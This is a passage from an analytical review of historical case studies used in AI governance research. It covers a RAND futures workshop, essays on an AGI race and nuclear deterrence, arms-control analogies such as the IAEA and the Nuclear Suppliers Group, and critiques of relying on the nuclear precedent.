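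Such scenarios need checking, and the growth figure is an example. To grow twentyfold in 20 years, an economy must grow by about 16% a year (20^(1/20) ≈ 1.16). One of the workshop's case studies cites a McKinsey forecast that AI might add up to 3.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth in advanced economies. Even if the whole world gained that much on top of 3% growth, its economy would be only about three and a half times as large after 20 years. Participants challenged the figure, pointing out that new technology has not always made workers more productive.

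### The historical cases and the day's steps

The Long Run Institute wrote about jobs, growth and monopoly. During the first Industrial Revolution, wages took around 70 years to catch up with productivity, though some recent research finds a shorter delay. Edison began distributing electric power in 1882, but it took about 40 years to have a large effect on the economy. Around 1900, single companies came to control electricity, trams or telephones in many cities, and governments responded with regulation, lawsuits or public ownership.

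The cases are readable, but not all their evidence is solid. One chart, citing three modern histories, shows consumer confidence before and after the American food and drug law of 1906. Regular surveys of consumer confidence began only in the 1940s, and the case study does not explain how anyone measured it earlier.

Lempert and colleagues ran the exercise in six steps:

1. They sent participants the scenarios and about 30 pages of history beforehand.
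2. In the morning they split the participants into two groups and gave each group one scenario. The members imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how AI had unexpectedly made the world flourish. They had an hour to decide what people had done between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises had helped or hindered.
3. A journalist who covers AI interviewed a representative of each group as if promoting the book.
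4. Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented the history.
5. The groups spent another hour revising their explanations.
6. Everyone met to discuss what governments should do in the near term. The plan was to look for steps that both futures required, since those might make sense whatever happened.

### From enhanced humans to a rule for implants

The *Singularis* group began its explanation with medicine. In its account, patients with chronic illnesses or disabilities ask for AI-based treatments, regulators approve them, and the treatments eventually give people abilities no human has had before. The group wondered where treatment ends and enhancement begins, and who would decide which enhancements to allow. The table extends this idea into a full chain of events, with invented dates and intermediate steps, and includes a doubt drawn from the workshop's histories at each stage.

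| Date | What must have happened | Doubt raised by the history |
|---|---|---|
| 2045 | Enhanced and ordinary people live together on good terms | Ordinary workers' pay could lag for decades, as wages did in the Industrial Revolution |
| 2040 | Most people who want an enhancement can afford one | One company might control the market, as with electricity in many cities |
| 2035 | Healthy people start using implants designed for patients | Electricity took 40 years to transform the economy, so the dates may be far too early |
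| 2030 | Regulators approve the first AI implants as treatments | Patients cannot judge quality for themselves, as food and drug buyers could not before 1906 |
| Today | Regulators decide what an approval will cover | |

The present decision is whether approving an implant as a treatment should also cover later software updates that add new abilities. If it does, society could move from treatment to enhancement without anyone deciding that it should. A regulator could instead require a new approval for each such update. It could also make manufacturers let patients switch to another company's software. The first rule addresses a problem much like "predicate creep" in medical devices. The second would also be useful in *Rising Choir*, where everyone depends on V.O.I.C.E. and household robots, so it passes the organisers' test of suiting more than one future.

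The participants' own conclusions were much more general. They wanted rules that encourage innovation while protecting the public, new approaches to monopoly, more technical expertise in government, and cooperation among many countries. Few people would object to these conclusions, and the participants could have reached most of them without the scenarios or the history.

### Did the history improve the results?

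Lempert and colleagues report that the groups spent the morning mostly criticising the scenarios and sketching familiar pathways, and took a broader view after lunch. The history appeared to them to play an important part in this change. But the participants were also spending a second hour on the same problem, after hearing what the other group had said. They had received the history before they arrived, so the morning does not show how they would have reasoned without it.

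Some of the afternoon's discussion matched the organisers' hopes. The *Rising Choir* group considered how to rebuild institutions designed for the twentieth century, and discussed cases in which people had managed shared resources without a central government. But it also concluded that AI would be less transformative than some people expect. That may be realistic, or it may be because the group had read only about technologies that took decades to spread. In the other group, some participants said regulation had killed innovation in railways, while others blamed trade unions. A historian could have tested both claims, but the published account doesn't include a resolution.

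That account also seems to include material from after the workshop. Its summary of the afternoon cites DeepSeek as evidence that useful AI may need less capital than people thought, but the Chinese company became widely known for this only in January 2025, seven months after the workshop.

Having run the pilot, the organisers would now let participants write their own scenarios, even if the workshop took two days, and would provide more detail and data on matters such as jobs and the distribution of wealth. They would also invite a wider range of people, including ordinary citizens and people from marginalised communities. They did not formally evaluate whether the history made any difference, and suggest doing so through surveys before and after the workshop, analysis of the discussions, and a comparison of workshops with and without case studies.

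In a convincing test, every group would work on the same scenario for two rounds. Between rounds, a randomly chosen half of the groups would hear the history, while the others heard an equally long talk about current AI policy. Nobody would receive the history in advance. Judges who did not know which talk a group had heard would then read the transcripts, count the distinct policies the group proposed, and note whether it named someone who could carry out each one. They would also need to rate the quality of the proposals, because history might lead a group to produce more ideas but not better ones.

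Such a test would need many more groups than the two in the 2024 workshop. People in a discussion influence one another, so each group counts as one observation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation, which is a big effect, the organisers would need about 17 groups of each kind, or roughly 200 people in groups of six.

### Five essays on a race to AGI

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers a closer and more dangerous future. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and RAND commissioned its five essays on how a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), mainly between the United States and China, might affect peace. AGI usually means AI that can do a wide range of important tasks at least as well as people. Open Philanthropy helped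 fund RAND's part of the project.

The editors did not impose a definition of AGI or an arrival date. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years. Some of their disagreement about history is therefore a disagreement about how much time governments have.

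#### Can AGI cancel nuclear deterrence?

The political scientist James Fearon wrote the essay that depends most on nuclear history. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Even a much richer and stronger country therefore cannot safely invade a nuclear-armed one. AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

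Fearon thinks both are very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at about the same time, in an operation that nobody could rehearse. If it had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 targets, its chance of destroying all of them would be 0.99^100, or about 37%, so at least one weapon would probably survive. A country facing a good missile defence could smuggle bombs in or send them by sea. Fearon cites Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia developed partly in response to American missile defence.

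If he is right, governments have less reason to race for AGI or to attack a rival that is ahead. He is more worried that AI will help small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust. His main historical example, North Korea, is weaker than his general argument. He uses it as evidence that a poor state with nuclear weapons can deter far stronger enemies, but nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. It was allied with China for most of that time and could shell Seoul with conventional artillery.

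Karl Mueller of RAND adds that leaders' beliefs may matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon might attack the rival's laboratories or data centres. Mueller recommends making AI infrastructure hard to cripple and warns the leading country against exaggerating what AGI could do for its armed forces. A sequel, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues that the United States should make avoiding strategic disaster its first priority, however the race unfolds.

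#### What made the early Cold War dangerous

Kreps and Brundage draw opposite advice from the years before 1962. Kreps blames the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba on uncertainty, which led the superpowers to misread each other's abilities and intentions. She expects the period before AGI to be dangerous for the same reason, so she concludes that developing it quickly and fairly openly would be safer than developing it slowly and in secret. Once AGI exists, governments could also use it to predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

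Brundage points out that the superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They needed years to develop ideas about deterrence and build habits of communication, while the balance in AI can change within weeks or months. He therefore wants common safety and security standards in place before a crisis. He expects companies and governments to cut corners if they race without restraint.

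The history supports Brundage more than Kreps. All the crises Kreps cites happened after the atomic bomb had arrived, so they are poor evidence that the arrival of a powerful technology ends a dangerous period of uncertainty. Better information did not always reduce tensions. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and many historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba. Kreps's argument is stronger on intentions, since both sides did misjudge each other's badly, but developing AI faster would not reveal them.

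#### An inspectorate or a cartel?

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also political scientists, reject the idea of an IAEA for AI. They argue that states accepted nuclear inspectors because nuclear plants are separate from most other industry, so inspecting one reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Military and civilian AI, however, look alike and are spreading through the whole economy. An inspector who learned enough to tell them apart would also learn valuable secrets.

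Vaynman and Volpe prefer to copy the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on conditions for exporting nuclear technology. Leading states and companies would form a similar "cartel" and require military AI to carry identifying marks or run on distinct hardware. Companies would join to keep access to government customers. Vaynman and Volpe say the suppliers' group began with concerns about fair commercial competition and addressed the spread of weapons later. But the suppliers first met after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, so security was a motive from the start. It may take a similar shock to bring AI companies and rival governments together.

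Their best evidence that governments can make military technology recognisable comes from rockets. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos and left space rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. However, they built the silos to help the missiles survive an attack. An identifying mark gives an army no such benefit, and a state that wanted to cheat could leave it off. Other members would then need inspections to find the unmarked systems, which is the problem the cartel was supposed to avoid.

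Brundage, by contrast, wants a verification system modelled on the IAEA and its counterpart for chemical weapons. Like Baker, he would begin with advanced chips and account for how their owners use most of them. The editors understate this dispute when they write that the contributors "broadly agree" that traditional arms control does not suit AGI. The two proposals partly concern different rules. Counting chips suits limits on training, but a ban on certain military uses would face the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Brundage himself doubts that outward signs alone will show whether a data centre is doing military or civilian work.

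The editors do not choose among the essays. They leave policymakers with three dilemmas: whether speed or caution is safer, how to allow for false beliefs about AGI, and whether rivals can cooperate selectively while they compete.

### A framework built on short examples

*National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a CSET paper that grew partly out of a 2016 Pentagon study, also uses the past to raise questions about the future, but has no case studies. Daniels and Chang compare AI with the Industrial Revolution and suggest that a major invention can change national power by creating new sources of it, making old sources more or less important, and altering what states try to achieve. For example, railways made access to steel more valuable. They expect AI to make computing power and scientific talent more valuable, and the size of a country's population less important.

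These categories help generate questions, but one-sentence examples cannot show how often the pattern holds. Daniels and Chang write that before industrialisation, conquest was a main way to gain wealth and security, and afterwards states could grow by raising productivity instead. Yet industrial countries divided up most of Africa between the 1880s and 1914, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 partly for its coal and iron. A full case study of either conquest would have shown that industry can also give states new reasons and better means to take territory.

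## Where the studies agree, where they conflict and what their designs can show

Daniels and Chang could pick whichever example suited their point. Someone writing a full case study has less freedom, because a full account also includes the parts that don't suit the point, but they still choose which case to study. Writers in these programs repeatedly chose the same cases and sometimes reached opposite conclusions about them.

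### The same few precedents

The table shows how often each precedent appears in eight programs that each studied several cases. It omits the nuclear histories from GovAI, MIRI and RAND, which would increase the nuclear total. Karnofsky's open call produced several dozen studies, but the table includes only those on banking, biosafety, nuclear safeguards, the chemical industry and farm animals.

| Precedent | Programs, out of eight | Where it appears |
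|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, inspections or power | 6 | Belfer, Vermeer, Black and colleagues, both Microsoft rounds, open call |
| Computing (the internet, cybersecurity, encryption) | 5 | Belfer, Vermeer, Black and colleagues, Microsoft in 2025, CSET and CNAS |
| Biology (biotechnology, biological weapons, laboratory safety) | 5 | Belfer, Vermeer, Black and colleagues, Microsoft in 2025, open call |
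| Aviation and aerospace | 4 | Belfer, Black and colleagues, both Microsoft rounds |
| Banking and finance | 4 | Both Microsoft rounds, open call, CSET and CNAS |
| Medicines and medical devices | 3 | Microsoft in 2025, CSET and CNAS, RAND and the Long Run Institute |
| Climate science, particle physics, nanoscience, landmines, the chemical industry, worker safety, building standards, farm animals, electricity | 1 each | Various |

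The studies use "nuclear" to refer to different things. Vermeer describes how governments tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, while Cantero and Poletto Antonacci describe how engineers test nuclear power stations. The six nuclear cases therefore partly cover different subjects, and an official would draw different lessons from them.

The lists still overlap because sponsors chose models that were already being discussed for AI, as two of them openly state. Microsoft explains in the foreword to its 2024 book that bodies such as ICAO, IAEA and FATF had begun to come up in conversations about AI policy, and that it wanted to learn more about them. Vermeer's rule, to study models that influential people were already proposing, is almost the same. Five of the six institutions in Microsoft's book, all but the Financial Stability Board, also appear as models in *International Institutions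 for Advanced AI* (Trager 2024), which has the same title as a 2023 paper by Ho, Trager and others.

Studying a popular precedent is a good way to check a popular idea. Officials who were drawn to an IAEA for AI could learn from Findlay how small the agency's budget is and how much it depends on what states will accept. But choosing cases by popularity cannot reveal a better precedent that nobody has mentioned. It also reinforces itself, because a proposal makes an institution famous, researchers study it because it is famous, and their studies then make it look like the natural comparison.

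Commissioning case studies can also be slow. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution to govern AI had already faded by March 2024. Microsoft's book came out that May and Vermeer's report that August.

Famous institutions are also mostly ones that lasted, and studying only survivors can lead to the opposite of the right conclusion. Suppose governments founded 30 agencies with inspectors, of which six still exist, and five without, of which two still exist. The agencies without inspectors survived twice as often (40% against 20%), but someone who studied only the eight survivors might conclude that inspectors help an agency last, because six of the eight have them.

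### Precedents that hardly anyone chose

California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on the most advanced AI models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), draws on oil and tobacco, two industries that appear in none of the eight programs. In both, companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. Cigarette makers publicly disputed the link between smoking and lung cancer long after their own scientists had accepted it. Exxon's researchers were forecasting global warming quite accurately by the early 1980s, but the company spent years afterwards stressing how uncertain the science was.

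The group adds that it does not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. The comparison is still useful, because much of the advice from other programs assumes that developers will honestly report what they find. Microsoft's 2024 plan, for example, relied on developers to notify their governments before training a powerful model. Oil and tobacco show what can happen when a company has both the best evidence of a danger and the most to lose from publishing it, and a company is unlikely to sponsor a case study of that problem.

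Trager lists several more institutions that the eight programs left out. One is Gavi, an alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000 and has both governments and vaccine makers on its board. Microsoft chose CERN as its main example of shared access to expensive resources, but CERN mostly serves scientists from the fairly rich countries that pay for it, so anyone who wants poorer countries to benefit from AI would probably learn more from Gavi. Trager also lists ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France whose members include the United States, China and Russia. ITER is years late and billions over budget, so studying it alongside CERN would show anyone planning a joint AI laboratory how such projects can go wrong.

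Trager also names the scientific panel that advises on the ozone layer, which would make an unusually good comparison with the IPCC. Both panels assess research for governments that are negotiating under a treaty. Greenhouse gas emissions kept rising, whereas under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 countries stopped making almost all the chemicals that destroy ozone. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The contrast suggests that a panel's procedures explain little about whether governments act on its findings, which matters for proposals to create an IPCC for AI.

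### Three conflicting verdicts

Allen and Chan's Belfer study and Vermeer's RAND report overlap most, and they disagree about all three subjects that both cover.

| Subject | Belfer study, 2017 | Vermeer, 2024 | Main source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | A "partial failure" of American management, because of accidents | "Unequivocal successes", because of non-use and limited spread | Definitions and goals |
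| Biotechnology | Weapons makers can use the same equipment and skills as medical researchers | Genetic engineering is not dual-use | Definitions, and partly period |
| The early internet and its security | Decades of vulnerability to attack | No overt risk to safety or national security at the start | Period, and partly facts |

#### Nuclear risk

Allen and Chan graded the US government on how well it had protected people from catastrophe, and marked it down for accidents. Vermeer looked at worldwide results: nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945, only ten states have ever acquired them, and many countries have civilian nuclear power. But he also writes that efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war had only "mixed success", so the two verdicts differ less than their labels do.

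Allen and Chan agree with Vermeer on the facts here but reach a different verdict, because Vermeer calls something a governance failure only when a breach of the rules leads to a bad outcome. By that definition, a hydrogen bomb that fell on North Carolina without exploding hardly counts, but Allen and Chan give it a lot of weight.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of nuclear war had been a constant 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one from 1945 to 2024 would have been about 45% (0.99^79 ≈ 0.45). At 2% a year, it would still have been about 20%. Some eighty years without nuclear war are therefore compatible with a level of risk that few people would accept from AI, so anyone designing AI rules should prefer a definition of failure that includes near misses.

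Allen and Chan graded peaceful use and protection from catastrophe as separate goals, whereas Vermeer weighs them together. He writes that Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced many parts of the present system for containing it.

#### Biotechnology

Vermeer and the Belfer study would presumably agree that a laboratory can use the same fermenters and trained staff to make a vaccine or a weapon. Vermeer answers "No" under dual use because he treats biological weapons as a separate subject, citing the international ban on them. But a ban does not change what a tool can do. Chemical weapons are also illegal, yet chlorine, which purifies drinking water and was used as a poison gas in the First World War, is generally regarded as dual-use.

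Vermeer's other reason is that the table covers policy only at the time of the Asilomar conference. That limit does not hold throughout the report, because his history of genetic engineering continues to the gene-edited babies of 2018, and he later states, without giving a date, that neither technique is dual-use. The dual-use label matters because he recommends the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous and easy to obtain, which people could misuse on purpose.

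#### The early internet

Most of this conflict arises because the studies consider different periods. Vermeer asks what risks the internet posed when engineers first built it, while Allen and Chan consider the attacks of the following decades. Vermeer also counts the damage from weak "export-grade" encryption under his encryption case, so it does not affect his rating of the internet.

Vermeer writes that the internet's risks to safety and national security were "largely unforeseen", but also notes that early developers worried about information security almost from the start. In 1970 a Pentagon task force under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND itself, concluded that existing technology could not secure a shared computer open to untrusted users. If nobody could have foreseen the risks, the internet illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, and the best advice for AI is to keep rules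 easy to change. If experts gave warning and developers went ahead anyway, officials need a way to make developers respond to such warnings.

Agreed definitions would remove most of these disagreements. Two researchers could also code the same cases separately and see how often their answers matched, a routine check in political science. Vermeer is the sole author of his report, which had two peer reviewers from RAND, and he mentions no second coder.

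### Does repeated advice count as independent support?

A policymaker who finds the same advice in four reports will trust it more, but how much more they should trust it depends on whether the four authors had separate reasons for it. In the simplest case, where n estimates each have a correlation of ρ with every other, they contain as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. Six studies with a correlation of 0.5 would contain as much as about 1.7 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between these studies, but it is clearly well above zero.

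Vermeer, Black and colleagues, Baker and Brundage all give some version of the advice to control chips and data centres instead of software. Hatz finds it in several more works, which treat advanced chips as the AI equivalent of uranium and plutonium. Despite the number of reports, this advice rests on only two historical cases. Nearly all of them rely on nuclear history, in which inspectors tracked material far better than anyone tracked knowledge. Vermeer adds encryption, where controls on software failed.

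Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, in one of these works, acknowledge two limits of the comparison: chips are not radioactive, so inspectors will find them harder to detect than nuclear material, and releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

Several programs also advise governments to combine features of different institutions rather than copy a single one. Microsoft and the Carnegie Endowment both reached this view in early 2024, and both used the political science idea of a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping bodies with none in overall charge. Microsoft argues that formal treaties were easier to agree when ICAO was founded at the end of the Second World War than they are now, and it may well be right. The two organizations examined much the same institutions using the same theory, so their agreement adds little to the case that either makes alone.

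The studies also have people and sources in common. Vermeer thanks Benjamin Boudreaux, who later wrote RAND's history of nuclear diplomacy, and cites the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's 2018 chapter on nuclear arms control about ten times. Barnhart and Dafoe wrote for GovAI and also worked with Ho on international institutions. Matheny and Open Philanthropy connect several of the sponsors. These links don't make the advice wrong, but a mistake in Maas's chapter could have passed into Vermeer's report and on to its readers.

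Some advice recurs because it is vague. Vermeer, Microsoft, and the participants in the RAND and Long Run Institute workshop all want governments to cooperate with companies or other countries. Advice this general fits any historical case, so its appearance in three programs is not evidence for it.

Other recommendations have better support. The CSET and CNAS group and the specialists Microsoft brought together in December 2024 both concluded that testing should continue after a product is on the market. Both groups considered medical devices, banking and cybersecurity, but they had different sponsors and speakers, and each case supports continued testing for a different reason. Medical devices change in small steps until they differ substantially from the version that was approved, banks alter their holdings every day, and attackers find software flaws that the makers missed.

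The recommendation that companies should not choose their own inspectors may have the strongest evidence. That evidence comes from chemical plants, credit ratings and airliners, which have different dangers and regulators, and the chemical case includes pollution figures that can be compared. Fewer programs recommend this than recommend partnership, so ranking recommendations by how often they appear would wrongly put partnership higher.

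### What 43 studies do with the nuclear comparison

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the most systematic attempt to find out how researchers use the nuclear precedent. She searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, a preprint server and the open web for English-language works that mentioned both AI and a nuclear term such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works she selected.

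Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz excluded works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI. This left 43 works.

She sorts them into four problem areas:

- *The early development of a powerful technology.* Grace, Ord, and Zaidi and Dafoe belong here, with their interest in secrecy and in the brief period after 1945 when radical plans seemed possible.
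- *International security and strategy.* One work, by Ding, compares American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. It finds that the more complex the technology, the more the two sides must trust each other, because explaining how it works can expose secrets.
- *International institutions and agreements.* The IAEA is the favourite model, and most of those who discuss it also stress its limits.
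- *Safety regulation within a country.* In this newer group, researchers look at reactor safety, liability for accidents and the reporting of incidents. Hatz finds them fairly optimistic.

The second group includes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues, in which work on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. They also find that a race is especially dangerous when the competitors are close together. Archival research could not have produced either result, but part of the model's structure comes from nuclear arms races.

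Hatz's main conclusion is that the comparison is useful in three ways, even if AI is not much like a bomb. First, it provides concepts. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Second, it shows what not to do. Third, it widens the range of policies people are willing to discuss, because anyone proposing international control of AI chips can point out that American officials once proposed the same for uranium.

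The second use needs more similarity than Hatz allows, because a failure is a warning only if its cause is also present in the new case. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. That is a good warning for a country with a long lead in AI, but much less informative for two countries that are level. Hatz is more convincing when she says that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI is a lesson in itself, though most of that lesson comes from knowing about AI.

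Borrowed concepts also bring assumptions. Mutual destruction deterred the superpowers because each knew it could not stop the other's missiles. A government is in a different position if it can't tell which of its rival's data centres matter, or if it could repair its own within weeks, and using the familiar name may hide this difference.

The review is a useful survey of the literature but only a limited test of the comparison. Hatz excluded works that make no recommendations, which left out some of the writers most likely to think the comparison useless. She does describe their criticism, much of which appeared in magazines and newspapers. Her sample also includes the Belfer study, Vermeer, Black and colleagues, Grace, Ord, Baker, Boudreaux, and Zaidi and Dafoe, so the review can't independently confirm their conclusions.

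Hatz notices that early works mostly concern the 1940s, while more recent ones concern the IAEA and later treaties. She suggests that AI may be moving so fast that the most relevant part of nuclear history changes before researchers can finish writing about it.

### Is non-proliferation the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, make the case against the comparison. They are hardly outsiders. Horowitz directs Perry World House, which commissioned essays on the race to AGI with RAND, and Kahn works at CSET. They give three reasons:

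1. AI is far more general. Nuclear fission has one overwhelmingly important political use and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while people can apply AI to almost anything.
2. AI has no input that a few governments can keep from everyone else, as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. One Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, but smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China, and Chinese firms may learn to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.
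3. The strategic value of AI rises gradually. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an old AI model is simply worse than a new one. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

Horowitz and Kahn overstate the second reason, which matters most for policy. Nuclear controls leaked too. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, yet few people conclude that controlling nuclear material was pointless. A control's value depends on how long it delays a rival and what the government does in the meantime, and Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls gain time.

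Their better argument is that keeping the best chips from a country prevents little if a freely available model just behind the frontier is good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals. This objection to the policy is serious for someone worried about ordinary cybercrime, but weaker for someone worried about abilities that only the largest training runs produce.

The objection applies most strongly to any lasting bargain in which a few countries keep advanced AI and the rest promise to do without it. Although Vaynman and Volpe reject an IAEA for AI as firmly as Horowitz and Kahn do, the objection also applies to the cartel they proposed, because a cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere.

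This objection applies only partly to Baker's plan for inspecting chips. Two governments that have agreed to limit training need to account for each other's large data centres, which is easier than keeping chips from a country that has made no such agreement, though smuggled chips would still worry them. The objection largely does not apply to Vermeer, because he wants a nuclear-style agency only if inspectors have something physical to monitor. Horowitz and Kahn in effect predict that they won't.

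The objection does not apply to advice that uses nuclear history for other purposes. Ord's argument for doing safety research early depends on how quickly secrets leak, and Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about secrecy depends on how governments make decisions. Neither requires an input that anyone can control. The objection also does not apply to advice drawn from drug testing, aviation and banking, some of which Horowitz and Kahn favour.

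Horowitz and Kahn replace one set of precedents with another. They recommend the FDA, ICAO, the International Telecommunication Union (which coordinates radio frequencies, among other things) and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as models for managing widely available abilities. These models fit AI only loosely. Few organisations can develop a new drug or build an airliner, and the FDA can keep a product off the market altogether, which makes it a strange model for software that anyone can download. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea convention. Each of these comparisons needs the same scrutiny that Horowitz and Kahn give to the nuclear one.

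Horowitz and Kahn disagree with Hatz less than their titles suggest. They attack non-proliferation as a template for policy, and Hatz reports that many researchers also think it wrong to copy any single institution directly. Their main disagreement is over her third use. Hatz values the nuclear comparison partly because it makes radical proposals respectable, while Horowitz and Kahn think such proposals take time away from more practical ones. Case studies cannot settle this, because the answer depends on how dangerous AI will be and how soon.

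### What each design can support

A writer who draws advice from history can describe options that governments have tried or considered, warn that an approach failed and might fail again, or claim that a policy caused an outcome. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before it.

| Design | Describing options | Warning of failure | Showing that a policy caused an outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
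| Scored comparison (Belfer) | Good for broad approaches | Weak, because a single grade hides which decision went wrong | Very weak: every technology had a different policy |
| Comparison by traits (Vermeer) | Good, with conditions attached | Fair, mainly through encryption | Very weak: too few cases for the number of traits |
| Single history (GovAI, MIRI, RAND) | Detailed but narrow, including options that officials rejected | Strong where AI shares the cause of the failure | Can trace a decision, but has nothing to compare it with |
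| Cases by outside experts (Microsoft) | Strong on how institutions work in practice | Depends on whether the sponsor includes failures | Weak, unless the expert brings in outside studies |
| Paid open call (Karnofsky) | Very wide, but uneven | Strong in the best studies | Possible where an author finds statistical work to cite |
| Workshop on standards (CSET and CNAS) | Good on practical obstacles | Fair, though it relies on speakers' accounts | Weak |
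| Workshop on imagined futures (RAND and the Long Run Institute) | New options that nobody has tried | Weak | None about policy, though a trial could test the method |

All seven designs are at least adequate for describing options, which is useful because an official who has never heard of a safety case or a bank stress test can't propose one. The main risk is that the studies cover only familiar options. A sponsor can easily reduce this risk by asking for a few cases that nobody has mentioned.

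To draw a warning from a past case, a reader needs to know why something failed, so detail matters more than the number of cases. A reader who sees "partial failure" in a table learns only that something went wrong. Zaidi and Dafoe studied American officials closely enough to show how secrecy kept better estimates of the Soviet program out of the discussion, so a reader can ask whether the same thing could happen inside an AI company.

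*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes case comparison as a way to draw lessons from one case that apply to many. This works only if the case resembles the others in whatever produced the result. Most of these researchers picked episodes because they were dramatic, which is some reason to doubt that the episodes are typical.

Claims about causes are the hardest to support, because they depend on what would have happened under a different policy. Suppose a country creates a safety agency and its air accidents fall from ten per million flights to six, while accidents in a similar country without an agency fall from ten to seven over the same years. Better aircraft probably account for three of the four fewer accidents in the first country, and the agency for one. Without the comparison, the agency would seem to have prevented all four. Allen and Chan claim that formal safety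 organisations improved outcomes "across all cases", but they make no such comparison, so their evidence cannot show whether the improvement came from the organisations or from other changes, such as better technology.

The evidence that comes closest is a comparison, cited by von Knebel, of chemical plants inside and outside the Responsible Care program. Economists could make it because American law required both groups to report their toxic releases. But firms chose whether to join, so the result depends on how well the economists accounted for that choice.
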